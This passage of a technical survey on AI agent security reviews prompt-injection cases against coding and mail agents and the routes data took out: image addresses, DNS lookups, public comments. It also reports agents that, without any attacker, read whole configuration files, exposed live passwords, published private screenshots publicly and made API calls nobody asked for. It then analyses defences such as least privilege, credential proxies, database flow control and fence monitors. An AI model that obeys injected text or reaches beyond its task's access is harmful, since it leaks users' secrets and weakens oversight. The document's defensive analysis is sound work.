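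One model carried out the attack in half of the attempts, while two others refused. Copilot can choose the model automatically, and according to Adversa the user then does not see which one is running. A company that relies on a model's refusals would therefore need to set Copilot to always use that model. GitHub declined to treat the finding as a vulnerability.

Approval protects more when it comes before the agent reads the data. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, that the security company Manifold published in July. Another browser extension could imitate a user's click and make the assistant read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high by default, and critical for users who had turned on "Act without asking", because the assistant then read the data silently.

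### Leaks without an attacker

An agent can also expose secrets while trying to do what its user asked. Udinmwen (2026), in *'I leaked secrets'*, reported one such case in November 2026. During a routine code review, a coding assistant could not find its configuration file, so it collected all of the computer's variables and exposed live passwords. The report also describes an assistant that repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions and admitted to leaking production passwords and tokens for a personnel system.

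The admission is weak evidence, because a model can produce a plausible account of events that did not happen. A log of its tool calls would be stronger evidence. But the mechanism is believable, because developers often keep passwords in the same files as harmless settings, and an agent that needs one setting may read the whole file. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites a survey of public GitHub repositories that found 24,008 secrets, 2,117 of them valid, in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools.

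Warnings did not prevent the repeated reads, probably because each new session started with an empty context.

Unless the model ran locally, the passwords had also gone to the company hosting it, where other people may get hold of them. *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services between July and November 2026. The prompts contained unique web addresses and decoy credentials that would alert Dragos if anyone used them. Third parties visited some of the addresses and used cloud credentials. Dragos attributes the exposure to compromised providers, unauthorised access by marketplaces that resell AI services, and poor data handling. The summary does not give the share of prompts that leaked, so the experiment shows that the risk is real but not how common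 it is.

A larger leak happened because agents tried to get around a missing feature. *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself* (Heaton, 2026) describes how developers asked coding agents to show their work before and after a change. GitHub's command-line program could not attach pictures to a proposed change, so the agents created public repositories, uploaded the screenshots there and linked to them. The security company Glow found more than 13,000 internal images from developers at over 300 organisations, including customers' billing records.

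The usual filters were badly suited to this leak because tools that scan code for passwords search text and do not look inside pictures. In 93% of cases, the images were also in an employee's personal account, which the employer did not monitor. Requiring approval before an agent creates anything public would have caught these uploads without any need to interpret the pictures.

An approval system can store secrets. When a user tells Claude Code not to ask again about a command, it saves the command, including any password in it, to a file. Some developers have published that file with their code. The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) reports that the security company Apiiro found 2,539 credentials exposed this way in 1,994 public repositories.

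Leaks like these also occur inside companies. TinyFish, which builds web agents, cites a paper on Uber's use of coding agents across more than 7,200 computers and 10,000 sessions a day. Uber found hundreds of credential exposures from developers using the agents as intended. *ADR* (2026), which describes a monitoring system at Uber, notes that the company keeps records of agent activity for 13 months and removes secrets from them where possible.

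An agent may also use a secret without revealing it to anyone new. In *Antigravity agent exposed local secrets and performed unrequested external API calls*, a user of Google's coding agent Antigravity complains that the agent read a local file of secrets, printed the access tokens for some Telegram bots and used them to contact Telegram. This is one person's unconfirmed account, but if it is accurate, a filter that looks for secrets being sent to new recipients could have missed the contact with Telegram, because Telegram had issued the tokens.

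Some security software acts at the moment of the read. The Hacker News (2026) describes an analysis by the security company Sophos of what its rules blocked AI agents from doing on customers' Windows computers during a week in June 2026. Attempts to access credentials made up 56.2% of the blocked activity. The most frequently triggered rule in that group blocks programs from decrypting passwords saved in the browser. The agents were often doing ordinary work for a developer, so these blocks can also interrupt legitimate tasks. The figures cover only one company's customers and don't show how many reads the rules missed.

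### Known theft and attacks in the wild

Researchers carried out the attacks on Copilot, GitHub, Agentforce and Rovo to demonstrate flaws. The clearest theft on record that involved agents began in August 2025, when criminals put malicious code into versions of Nx, a popular set of tools for software developers. According to Docker, the code searched infected computers for passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets, then published what it stole in public GitHub repositories. The campaign was named s1ngularity after those repositories.

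The malicious code also looked for AI coding agents on the computer. According to Okta's *The s1ngularity attack*, it prompted an agent to search the file system and list the files likely to contain secrets. Because the code was already running on the computer, it could give the agent instructions directly, and the criminals did not need a prompt injection. A filter that searched the agent's answer for passwords would probably have found only file names.

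There is less public detail about criminals using injections against agents. Freestone (2026) writes in *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat* that researchers at Google and Forcepoint had reported such attacks on working systems in late April 2026. Freestone is an executive at Kiteworks, which sells data-protection software, and the article does not name a victim. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. Both reports are evidence of attempts, but neither establishes how often the attempts succeed.

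Incident databases can make the evidence look stronger than it is. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) covers flaws that Capsule Security found in Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Both vendors patched them. The entry, which an AI system wrote, describes a discovery by researchers and does not identify a theft, yet it states that attackers exploited the flaws in practice.

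The small number of known victims is only weak evidence that thefts are rare. In the Rovo demonstration the conversation looked normal afterwards, and in the Copilot CLI test nothing appeared on the screen. A company attacked in the same way might find out only if someone examined a log of its outgoing requests.

### Which cases a better filter would have stopped

A better check on outgoing data would have stopped EchoLeak, SalesBleed and the Rovo attack as the researchers carried them out. All three sent data to a destination that the user had no reason to contact, so checking the destination would have been enough, though in Rovo's case the check had to run before the tool call. These fixes are worth making, but they block only the routes that someone has thought of, as Salesforce's two repairs show.

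Preventing the GitHub attack and the configuration-file leak required a change before the agent read the data. In the GitHub attack, the agent posted the private text somewhere it normally wrote, and the text could have looked like any other comment. The reliable remedy was to keep the private repository out of reach while the agent handled a stranger's issue, or to remove the agent's ability to post publicly before it had read both the issue and the repository. In the configuration-file leak, the passwords were exposed as soon as the agent read them, so they had to be stored where it could not read them.

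Restricting outgoing connections would have blocked the upload in the Copilot CLI attack, but coding agents often need to download software from many sites, so a strict list of allowed sites is hard to maintain. Keeping production passwords off the developer's computer would have protected them from both this attack and the s1ngularity malware.

NVIDIA's security testers found similar weaknesses when they examined several agents over six months. The agents they could exploit typically had weak access controls, tools that could run any code, unrestricted outgoing connections or secrets stored as plain text. Filtering an agent's answers does not correct any of these weaknesses.

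| Case | Private data in reach | How untrusted text entered | Checks and when they ran | How data left | Change made or needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email, documents and chats | Email | Classifier before the read; link and image checks on the answer | Address of an image | Microsoft fixed it on its servers |
| GitHub issue | Private repositories | Public issue | Access control before each read and write | Public comment | GitHub added optional labels; the agent needed narrower access |
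| SalesBleed | Customer records | Public web form | Link redaction on the output | Domain name lookup | Salesforce closed the gap in its redaction |
| Atlassian Rovo | Jira, Confluence and connected services | Uploaded file | Web-search setting before the run, which left the page-opening tool available | Address of a web page | No fix when PromptArmor published; the tool needed a link check |
| Copilot CLI | Production passwords | Web page | Safety filters, which could not read the disguised text; no approval step | Request to the researchers' server | GitHub declined to treat it as a vulnerability; the passwords needed to be out of reach |
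| Configuration-file leak | Live passwords and access tokens | No attacker involved | Warnings after earlier reads | The read itself, if the model was hosted elsewhere | The passwords needed to be out of reach |

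## Limiting the credentials and data an agent can reach

In the GitHub attack, the agent could publish private files because its credentials gave it access to the private repository. A credential is anything a service accepts as proof that the sender may make a request, such as a password, an API key or an access token. The builder chooses an agent's credentials before the run starts. If none of them covers a mailbox folder, the mail service blocks the agent from opening it, whatever instructions the model receives.

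### Drawing up the permissions

Security engineers call the guiding rule least privilege: a component gets only the permissions it needs for its task. A builder can apply it to an agent in five steps:

1. List what the task has to read and what it has to change.
2. Issue credentials that cover those reads and writes and nothing else.
3. Give each credential the shortest lifetime that lets the task finish.
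4. Put reading and writing rights in separate credentials.
5. Keep the credentials themselves out of the model's context.

To answer Alice's question about this morning's bank message, the assistant has to read the message and something that identifies her account. It doesn't need write access, and it doesn't need to send mail or fetch web pages, so the builder can leave out both of those tools for this task. The answer on Alice's screen is then the only place the data can go.

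The assistant may not need the account number either. The lookup tool could take the last four digits quoted in the bank's message and return only whether they match, so the other twelve digits would never enter the context. An injection could still make the agent try one four-digit combination after another. But if the tool accepts only three tries per run, blind guessing has a 0.03% chance of success.

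The first step is the hardest to automate. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* contrasts agents with Android apps, whose developers can choose permissions in advance because each app does a fixed job. An agent receives its task in ordinary language, often with details missing, and may find halfway through that it needs another file. If the agent decides for itself what it may open, an attacker's text can influence the decision. In the paper's security model, an authorised user, administrator or developer sets the policy, and outside content cannot widen it. A builder could prepare a few sets of permissions, such as "read bank mail" and "draft a reply", and let Alice choose one before the agent reads anything.

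OpenAI's *Sandbox security*, a guide for developers who run agents on its platform, describes two keys with different permissions. The application's key has separate permissions for reading and writing agent sessions, and for reading and writing the vaults that store secrets. The environment where the agent's code runs gets a second key, which can only connect that environment to OpenAI. This limit matters because code written by the agent can read the second key.

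For Alice's mail, one credential could read messages and another could save drafts. If neither can send, Alice has to send each draft herself.

### Knowing a secret and being able to use it

If the assistant's context contains the mail token, an injection can make the assistant send it to an attacker. The attacker can then use the token from another computer, even after the run has ended, until the token expires or Alice revokes it. If the assistant can use the token without having it in its context, the attacker can use it only through the assistant, while the assistant is running.

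An access token can be kept out of the model's context without affecting how well the model understands an email. But the model can't summarise a medical letter without its text, so keeping a credential out of the context doesn't keep out the data it gives access to.

### How a proxy adds the credential

A credential broker lets an agent use a credential that it never receives. It is usually a proxy, a program that the agent's network requests pass through on their way out. Infisical's *Agent Proxy*, the documentation for a commercial product of this kind, describes the basic sequence. For Alice's assistant, it would work like this:

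1. Before the run, the builder stores the mail token with the proxy, outside the agent's environment, and specifies that it may go only to the mail service.
2. The agent's environment contains no token, or only a placeholder, which is a dummy value for software that expects one.
3. The model requests the bank's message. The mail tool turns this into a web request containing the placeholder and sends it.
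4. The proxy compares the request's destination with the permitted one. If they match, it replaces the placeholder with the real token and forwards the request.
5. The mail service receives a normal authorised request and returns the message, which enters the model's context.

If an injection makes the agent send the placeholder to the attacker's server, the destination does not match, so the attacker gets a useless string. The real token could still come back in a response, because some services repeat parts of a request in their error messages. An assessor can check for this by sending a faulty request and searching the reply for the token.

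Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* describes two proxies for Claude Code's cloud sessions. One stores "network secrets" and attaches each secret to requests for the hosts that the secret's owner has listed. The other handles GitHub. The git program inside the session has a limited credential, and the proxy verifies it and exchanges it for the user's real GitHub token.

The GitHub proxy also limits what the session can do with the real token. It blocks branch deletions and API requests for repositories the user has not attached to the session. If only the public repository had been attached, an agent handling the malicious issue from 2025 could not have read the private one through this proxy. The proxy doesn't limit which branches the agent can update, so a team has to protect important ones through GitHub's own settings.

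Adding a network secret can also widen an agent's access, because sessions can then generally reach the secret's host even if the environment's network setting would otherwise block it. If that host accepts uploads, it gives the agent another place to send sensitive data. Every session in the environment can use the secret until someone deletes it, regardless of who started the session. Docker lets users of its cloud sandboxes restrict a custom secret to one sandbox and to exact host names.

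### Credentials that the agent can read

Many developers put credentials in environment variables, named values that the operating system passes to programs. This keeps a password out of the source code, but any program the agent runs can print the variable, which puts the password in the agent's context. Scripts and tools run by GitHub's Copilot cloud agent can access the variables that developers configure for it. The documentation for the personal agent OpenClaw distinguishes protected secrets, which OpenClaw's interfaces never display after saving, from agent-readable variables, which the agent can print, transmit or store.

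Configuration files are just as exposed if the agent can open them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack in which an instruction hidden in a code file made Claude Code read API keys from a configuration file. The agent then sent them out inside a domain name lookup by running `ping`, a network test command. Claude Code required approval for many commands that could contact unknown sites, but mistakenly allowed `ping` to run without it.

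Storing a credential securely does not help if the agent later receives it in readable form. OpenAI recommends a secrets manager for long-lived credentials but warns that injecting a stored secret into the environment still exposes it to code the agent writes.

| Where the credential is | Can the agent read it? | What an injection can do |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration file within the agent's reach | Yes | Send it to an attacker, who can use it elsewhere |
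| Environment variable | Yes | Send it to an attacker, who can use it elsewhere |
| Environment during setup only | Only if setup left a copy | Nothing, unless there is a copy |
| Proxy outside the environment | No | Make authorised requests to permitted hosts during the run |

### Secrets removed before the agent starts

OpenAI's cloud version of Codex used to delete secrets before the agent began work. As OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* described in May 2026, setup scripts could first use the network and the secrets to install software, and the agent then worked offline by default. The service did not delete ordinary environment variables, which the agent could read throughout the task (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex Cloud Environments*).

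Removal works for a token used to download private software packages, because the run needs it only during installation. It would not work for Alice's mail token, because the assistant has to read her mail after it starts.

It is unclear whether Codex still works this way. *Meet the all new Codex Cloud* (VeitB, 2026), posted on OpenAI's developer forum on 30 September, announced a new version with reusable environments. CodeReport Global's *OpenAI Codex Cloud* (2026), which summarises the new documentation, describes environment variables that go directly to programs and network secrets that are represented by placeholders. A proxy replaces the placeholders with the real secrets only in encrypted web requests to permitted destinations. The summary does not mention secrets that exist only during setup.

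A builder who relied on the old behaviour can test the new service by using a made-up secret in the setup script, starting a task and telling the agent to search its variables and files for that secret. The search should include files because, according to CodeReport Global, each new task starts from the environment's saved file system. If the setup script writes a token into a configuration file, every later task may start with a copy of it.

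Claude Code's cloud sessions connect to the proxy for network secrets only after the setup script has finished, so the script cannot use those secrets. If the script needs a private token to install something, the builder may be tempted to put the token in the script or an environment variable. Anthropic warns that anyone who uses the environment can read both.

### Two tokens for Alice's mailbox

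Suppose Alice's mailbox contains 40,000 messages, including 300 password-reset notices, and receives 30 new messages a day. Her bank folder contains 120 messages and receives about one a month. One version of her assistant has a token that can read, send and delete mail anywhere in the mailbox for a year. Another has a token that can only read mail in the bank folder and expires after an hour.

The table counts what an injection could reach if the assistant also has its account lookup tool and can read its own mail token.

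| Within the attacker's reach | Mailbox-wide token, one year | Bank folder token, one hour |
|---|---|---|
| Existing messages | 40,000 | 120 |
| Existing password-reset notices | 300 | 0 |
| New messages before the token expires | About 10,950 | Probably none |
| Sending mail as Alice | Yes | No |
| Deleting mail | Yes | No |
| Alice's account number | Yes | Yes |

The folder token reduces the number of existing messages the agent can reach by 99.7%. Most of that reduction comes from the folder limit. If the mail service returns ten messages a second, an agent with an hour's access to the whole mailbox could still read 36,000 of its 40,000 messages.

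The short lifetime mainly prevents an attacker from using a stolen token later. An attacker with a token that lasts a year could request a password reset on another website months after the theft and read the notice when it arrives, but would have at most an hour to do this with a one-hour token.

If a proxy holds the token, the attacker cannot copy it and can read new mail only through the agent. But if the proxy renews tokens automatically, the agent keeps its access when a token expires, so the builder also has to end the session. OpenAI advises developers to rotate credentials regularly and revoke them immediately if they suspect exposure.

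The account number is exposed in both cases because it comes from a different tool. If the assistant still has its page fetcher, the attack on Alice described earlier works with either token. A narrow credential protects only the data outside its scope, so the attacker could also take the 120 bank messages, which may show her balances, her salary and the names of people she pays.

The folder can also contain strangers' text, even if every message in it really comes from the bank. A stranger could send Alice a penny with an instruction in the payment reference, and the bank might then include that reference in a genuine notice.

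### The confused deputy problem

The stranger who sent the penny isn't allowed to read Alice's bank folder, but the assistant is. If the instruction in the payment reference makes the assistant collect old bank messages, the assistant becomes the kind of confused deputy David C warned about.

As in the GitHub attack, the attacker can succeed even when every access check works correctly. The proxy adds the token because the request goes to the mail service, and the mail service returns the messages because the token grants access to the folder. Hiding the token from the model does not prevent this, because the attacker only needs the assistant to use it.

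A proxy can reduce the damage by checking more than a request's destination. A mail service may accept requests to read and to send messages at the same address, so a proxy that checks only the address will authorise both. A stricter proxy could allow only reads from a single folder. Claude Code's GitHub proxy applies a similar limit by refusing repositories that are not attached to the session. However, the proxy still has to permit the requests the task requires, and an attacker can make the agent send those same requests.

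*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also distinguishes access from use. A sandbox determines whether an agent can get information, but a system needs further controls over where that information goes. Some designs address the confused deputy problem by tagging each value with its source and permitted readers. Others withdraw rights from the agent during the run, once it has read untrusted text.

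### Data Flow Control inside a database

A permission for a whole database table can be too broad even when the agent needs to query the whole table. An agent that reports the average customer balance needs a result calculated from every balance, but it doesn't need to read any individual balance. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (Summers, Mohammed and Wu, 2025) proposes Data Flow Control, in which the database restricts results according to the rows that contributed to them. Administrators write the rules once, and the database applies them to every agent that queries it.

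The researchers' prototype, FlowGuard, is separate from FlowSeal, the defence described earlier. One of its rules could protect the balances. When a member of the public sends a query, the database drops any result that combines fewer than three people's records. An agent acting for that user could obtain the average balance in Leeds but not Alice's balance.

Another rule is meant to stop prompt injection. For a query *Q* on a database *D*, let *v* ⇝ *o* mean that the stored value *v* contributes to the output row *o*. The rule is:

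∀*o* ∈ *Q*(*D*), ∀*v* ∈ *D*: (*v* ⇝ *o*) ⇒ ¬Unsanitized(*v*)

No unsanitised value may contribute to anything the query returns. FlowGuard implements this with a column in every table that records whether each row is sanitised. Rows that users or agents write start as "false" and change to "true" only after a check, such as a person's review or a pattern match. FlowGuard drops every output row that depends on a row still marked "false".

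If Alice's inbox were a table in such a database, the attacker's message would reach the model only if it passed the check. But a pattern match can miss an attack, as Microsoft's classifier missed EchoLeak. Requiring a person to review every message would be safer, but it would remove much of the reason to have a mail assistant.

FlowGuard can also restrict some writes. In one example, an agent can change a user's status from "Created" to "Verified", but the database leaves the row unchanged on any other attempted transition. An injection could still make the agent verify the wrong user, because that transition is permitted.

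Summers and colleagues use provenance polynomials to define which rows contribute to a result. Suppose a query joins row *a*<sub>1</sub> with *b*<sub>1</sub> and with *b*<sub>2</sub>, then combines both pairs into one result. The polynomial is *a*<sub>1</sub> × *b*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>1</sub> × *b*<sub>2</sub>, where multiplication represents a join and addition represents combining alternatives. A database may reorganise the query for speed and calculate *a*<sub>1</sub> × (*b*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub>) instead. FlowGuard defines its rules on the expanded form, so the rules mean the same thing whichever form the database calculates.

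Recording the full polynomial for every result can slow a query by orders of magnitude. FlowGuard avoids this by rewriting the query to calculate only what the rule needs. For the three-person rule, it counts the distinct people in each group, looks up the role of the user who sent the query, and filters the results at the end.

The researchers measured FlowGuard's overhead on a selection of queries from TPC-H, a standard database benchmark, with one rule that dropped results based on fewer than 1,500 rows of a particular table. The overhead was close to zero for most queries, and some ran faster with the rule than without it. Two alternatives that recorded which rows contributed to each result had at least ten times FlowGuard's overhead.

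This is good evidence that simple rules can add little overhead, but the experiment did not measure resistance to attacks. It also tested only one rule, and an organisation might need hundreds or thousands. In early experiments with rules that combined values from several tables, performance fell considerably.

FlowGuard checks each query separately, so an agent can combine the results of permitted queries to work out data it could not query directly. For example, it could request the total balance of ten customers, then the total for nine of them. Both queries satisfy the three-person rule, but subtracting one total from the other gives the tenth customer's balance. Summers and colleagues leave violations across several queries to future research, along with tracking data after it leaves the database. If an agent puts a permitted result into an email, FlowGuard cannot control who receives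 it.

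## Withdrawing tools before the first untrusted read

Even if the assistant's credential is limited to Alice's bank folder, an instruction in a bank message can make the assistant misuse any tool it still has. A builder can reduce this risk by taking tools away partway through the run. A runtime monitor, which is trusted software outside the model, allows or denies each tool call. It can allow web requests at the start of a run and deny them all once the assistant has read text that a stranger may have written.

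The idea is older than language models. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) describes a monitor with two states that switches from the first to the second when a program reads a file, and from then on blocks every message the program tries to send. The monitor never examines the messages, so disguising their contents doesn't help an attacker.

Schneider also explains that no such monitor can block exactly the messages that leak, because a monitor follows a single run and detecting a leak requires comparing runs. The monitor has to enforce a stricter rule, which also blocks some harmless messages.

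### When an injection counts as a leak

Noninterference requires that an attacker see the same thing whatever the secret is. Many useful agents violate it without being attacked. Suppose Alice tells her assistant to send her calendar to anyone who emails to request a meeting. The assistant's replies depend on her calendar, so it violates noninterference even when it works as intended. Alice could write a policy that permits this release, but she would need another policy for the next task.

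Dongol instead compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor, but whose model never obeys instructions in untrusted content. An injection counts as a leak only if it lets the attacker distinguish two values of a secret that the attacker could not have distinguished by sending any email to the reference agent. An agent with no such leaks is secure relative to the reference agent.

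Suppose an attacker's email contains the instruction "send your calendar", and the assistant obeys. This isn't a leak by Dongol's standard, because the attacker could have got the calendar by requesting a meeting instead. If the email also makes the assistant include a password-reset code, that is a leak, because no email would make the reference agent send the code.

For a run *r*, let Sec(*r*) be the secrets the agent reads, Act(*r*) the text the attacker supplies, and Obs(*r*) the calls the attacker can observe. Noninterference requires Obs(*r*<sub>1</sub>) = Obs(*r*<sub>2</sub>) whenever Act(*r*<sub>1</sub>) = Act(*r*<sub>2</sub>). Relative security allows the observations to differ if the reference agent has runs *v*<sub>1</sub> and *v*<sub>2</sub>, starting from the same memory as *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub>, such that:

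- Sec(*v*<sub>1</sub>) = Sec(*r*<sub>1</sub>) and Sec(*v*<sub>2</sub>) = Sec(*r*<sub>2</sub>)
- Act(*v*<sub>1</sub>) = Act(*v*<sub>2</sub>)
- Obs(*v*<sub>1</sub>) ≠ Obs(*v*<sub>2</sub>)

The attacker's text can differ between the reference runs and the real ones, so a genuine meeting request can make an injected one permissible.

The standard considers which secrets the attacker can tell apart, not how much one email reveals. Suppose the plan is to tell anyone who emails a number whether it matches Alice's account number. An honest email then tests one guess. If an injection makes the agent send all 16 digits, that is still not a leak under the standard, because the attacker could have told any two account numbers apart by guessing one of them. Dongol also defines a stricter version, uniform relative security, which counts this as a leak.

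### The account number with and without a fence

Dongol's basic example closely matches the theft from Alice. Trusted software fixes a plan from her request before the agent reads any email:

1. Look up the account number.
2. Read the email.
3. Show Alice a summary.

The plan never fetches a web page, but the agent has a tool that can. If the model obeys the attacker's email after step 2, the monitor allows a web request containing her account number because the agent still has the tool. Different account numbers would produce different requests, while the reference agent would make no request. The agent is therefore not relatively secure.

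A fence is a monitor rule that withdraws chosen tools once the agent reads untrusted content. The monitor keeps a set *C* of permitted tools, which here initially contains the inbox and the page fetcher. When it allows an untrusted read, it replaces *C* with *C* \ *R*, where *R* is the set of tools to withdraw. If *R* contains the page fetcher, the model can still follow the email's instructions and request the attacker's page, but the monitor denies the request. The agent then writes the summary as planned.

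The fence works even if the injection goes undetected, and Alice loses nothing she needs for this task because the plan never fetches a page. Her full assistant can send mail, so *R* would have to include the mail tool as well.

Withdrawing only the tools that seem connected to the attacker is not enough. In another case that Dongol analysed, a malicious tool server hides an instruction in a tool's description to send Alice's message to the attacker through a trusted mail server. A fence that withdraws only the malicious server's tools doesn't stop this, because the agent can still use the mail server.

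### Where to place the lock

The plan can also include a call, which Dongol names a lock, to request the withdrawal. The builder chooses where to put the lock in the plan. Suppose an agent that can send mail needs both the attacker's email and the account number for its task.

| Order of steps | When an injected message can go out | What it can contain |
|---|---|---|
| Email, account number, lock | Between the email and the lock | The account number and anything else in memory |
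| Email, lock, account number | Between the email and the lock | Anything already in memory |
| Lock, email, account number | Never | Nothing |

The second order protects the account number, because the agent looks it up only after losing the mail tool. But the agent may have started with other private data in memory, perhaps from an earlier session, and an injected call made just before it loses the tool can send that data.

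In Dongol's formal model, the attacker chooses which text the language model treats as an instruction and at which steps it obeys. Only the third order is secure against every behaviour this allows. A real language model might usually finish its current work first, but the proof must also cover one that obeys immediately after the read, which could use any step before the lock to send something.

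A builder can create such a gap by accident. Some agents issue several tool calls at once, so a lock and a read might run in either order. The monitor has to process them one at a time, and the email must not enter the model's context until the monitor allows the read.

### What the fence theorem guarantees

According to the fence theorem, an agent is relatively secure if the monitor withdraws every tool that an injection can call at the first untrusted read. This holds for any plan and any text the attacker writes, under four conditions:

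- Trusted software fixes the plan in advance and carries it out, so the model cannot skip or change a step.
- Each injection causes a single tool call. The call can contain any secret, but when the model obeys must not depend on a secret or on the monitor's answers.
- Nothing gives a withdrawn tool back, including a later message from Alice.
- The attacker sees the content and order of the agent's messages, but not their timing or any denied requests.

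The proof compares the real agent and the reference agent step by step. When the real agent makes an injected call, the monitor denies it and stays in the same state, so the reference agent can wait. At every other step, both agents take the same action and get the same response from the monitor. To the attacker, each run of the real agent therefore looks exactly like a run of the reference agent. This also satisfies the uniform version of the standard. Dongol produced the proofs with help from Claude Code, and the proof checker Isabelle verified them.

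The first condition rules out the ordinary agent loop, in which the model chooses each call after reading the previous result. A fence can still deny such an agent the withdrawn tools. But without a fixed plan, there is no reference agent to compare the agent with, so the theorem does not cover what it does with its remaining tools.

The single-call condition matters because an injected program can leak data without making a forbidden call. Suppose the plan sends each email back to its sender, and the fence withdraws only the page fetcher. An injected program could replace the stored email with the account number, and the plan would then send that number to the email's sender. Dongol proves that a fence also works against injected programs if the system discards everything they write and the fence covers their reads as well as their calls.

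The deployment also has to match the model. Displaying a summary must not load an external image, as displaying Copilot's answer did in EchoLeak. Even Alice's own calendar is not a trusted source if it accepts invitations from strangers.

### When the task has to send something

If Alice asks the assistant to read a message and reply to it, the assistant needs the mail tool after the untrusted read. A fence that withdraws the tool before the read would block the reply Alice asked for along with any injected one. Relative security doesn't measure this loss, because the reference agent runs under the same monitor and cannot reply either. Even a monitor that denies every call is relatively secure, so an assessor has to test separately whether the agent completes its tasks.

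The GitHub attack described earlier involves the same trade-off. In Dongol's version, the agent publishes the private data in a pull request (a proposed code change). A fence prevents this but would also block a genuine pull request that fixes the reported issue.

*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) extends the fence theorem from leaks to unwanted actions. An agent has relative integrity if an attacker can cause only actions that the reference agent could also take, given the same trusted inputs. In an example from AgentDojo, a benchmark of injection attacks, a bill contains an instruction to make an extra payment to the attacker. The payment reveals no secret, so the agent is relatively secure, but it lacks relative integrity because the reference agent pays only once.

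Withdrawing the payment tool would stop the theft, but it would also prevent the agent from paying the bill. A narrower fix is to allow payments only to billers Alice already uses, so the agent can pay the bill but cannot send money to the attacker's account. An injection could still make the agent pay one of those billers twice.

Relative integrity doesn't prevent every fraud. If an invoice contains the instruction "change the payee to Mallory" and the agent follows it, the agent still meets the standard, because an invoice that named Mallory as the payee would have had the same result. To prevent this fraud, the builder has to change the plan, for example by taking the payee from Alice's own records.

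### Budgets and approvals

Several less drastic arrangements let an agent keep a tool after an untrusted read or get it back later. The table combines Dongol's verdicts on leaks and on unwanted actions.

| Arrangement | Prevents leaks? | Prevents unwanted actions? |
|---|---|---|
| One message allowed, sent before the untrusted read | Yes | Yes |
| One message allowed, planned for after the read | No | No |
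| Alice approves the use of a tool | No | No |
| Alice approves one exact call | Yes, if the attacker cannot observe timing | Yes |
| The agent may fetch only one approved address | Only against the two attacks tested | No |
| Tools return while old emails remain in the context | No | No |
| Tools return in a fresh session | Yes | Yes |

A budget limits how many times the agent can use a tool, but not what it uses the tool for. Suppose the monitor allows one message per run, and the plan is to answer an emailed meeting request using Alice's calendar. If the email also contains an injection, the model can send her password-reset code as its one message, and the monitor then denies the planned reply. The budget works if the agent sends its planned message before reading the email, because the monitor then denies any message the injection triggers.

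Approval lets the agent send a reply after reading untrusted text, but its effect depends on whether Alice approves a specific message or just the next one. Suppose she reads a draft and clicks "approve", and the monitor records only that the next message may go out. Before the plan sends her reply, the model follows an injected instruction and sends a message containing her private data. The monitor allows that message because it is the next one, then blocks the reply she approved.

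If the monitor records the exact message, an injection can at most make the agent send Alice's approved reply early. Dongol proves that this arrangement is relatively secure as long as the model doesn't obey injections forever and the attacker cannot observe timing. An attacker who can observe timing could make the agent try to send a secret just before the approved reply. The monitor would allow this only if the two were identical, so an early reply would tell the attacker that they match. This leak matters little if the secret is an account number and the reply is a paragraph, but more if both are a "yes" or "no".

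Real approval systems often don't tie an approval to the exact call. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) simulated attackers who changed a call after approval or used the same approval twice. Both attacks succeeded every time when the approval covered a whole run or session, and never when it covered the exact call. The paper also examined software for building agents and found that a user-approved action could be changed before it ran in four of the eight approval mechanisms that could be tested for this.

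The agent must also be unable to change its own approval settings. In a 2025 attack on GitHub Copilot that Dongol analysed, a comment in a source file contained instructions for the agent to turn off its approval prompts and then run a command. Copilot could edit the settings file without the user's approval. Microsoft's code editor now requires approval before an agent edits such files.

### Giving tools back

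An assistant that handles one email after another eventually needs its tools back. In one of Dongol's examples, the assistant regains its mail tool each day when a new report arrives from Alice. The report is trustworthy, but the attacker's email from the previous day is still in the model's context. As soon as the tool returns, the model follows the instructions in that email and sends the new report to the attacker.

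The safe alternative is to restore the tools only after starting a fresh session, which clears the context. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) independently proposes much the same rule. After a model has been exposed to untrusted text, the proposed system restores high-risk actions only if the context is reset or an outside procedure clears the text for use. The model cannot clear the text itself.

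Saved notes survive a fresh session. Dongol also models SpAIware, an attack published in 2024 in which a web page made ChatGPT save an instruction to its long-term memory. Later conversations loaded the instruction, which made ChatGPT display images whose addresses contained the user's messages. A fence can stop this if it treats loading the memory as an untrusted read. But an assistant that loads its memory at the start of every session would then start each one without its outgoing tools.

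Notes can also pass on bad decisions without an injection. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) studied agents that retrieved a policy after its owners had withdrawn it. In 62 runs, the first agent acted unsafely and recorded its decision in a journal. A second agent that read the journal repeated the action in 42 of those runs. Filtering what the second agent read reduced this to 13.

### Refusals that an attacker can see

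A denied call can still reveal information if the attacker learns of the denial. Suppose a private setting determines whether Alice's assistant may use an internal tool, and an injection makes the assistant call that tool. If an error message or public log shows the attacker that the monitor blocked the call, the attacker learns the setting.

Data can leak through a list of approved addresses in a similar way if an injection makes the agent request either an approved newsletter or a forbidden page, depending on a digit of the account number. A fence that withdraws the page fetcher entirely prevents this, because the monitor denies the request in either case.

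### Six rules for the monitor

Dongol draws six design rules from these cases:

1. Put the fence at the first untrusted read.
2. Control reads as well as calls. If the attacker runs the server, the agent's choice of which page to read can reveal a secret.
3. Approve exact calls, not tools.
4. Spend budgets before untrusted content arrives.
5. Give tools back only with a fresh session.
6. Do not let refusals reveal the arguments of the denied call.

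Each rule depends on the assumptions behind the case it came from. The third also relies on exact approval, which protects Alice only if she notices when a call is wrong.

### Approval fatigue

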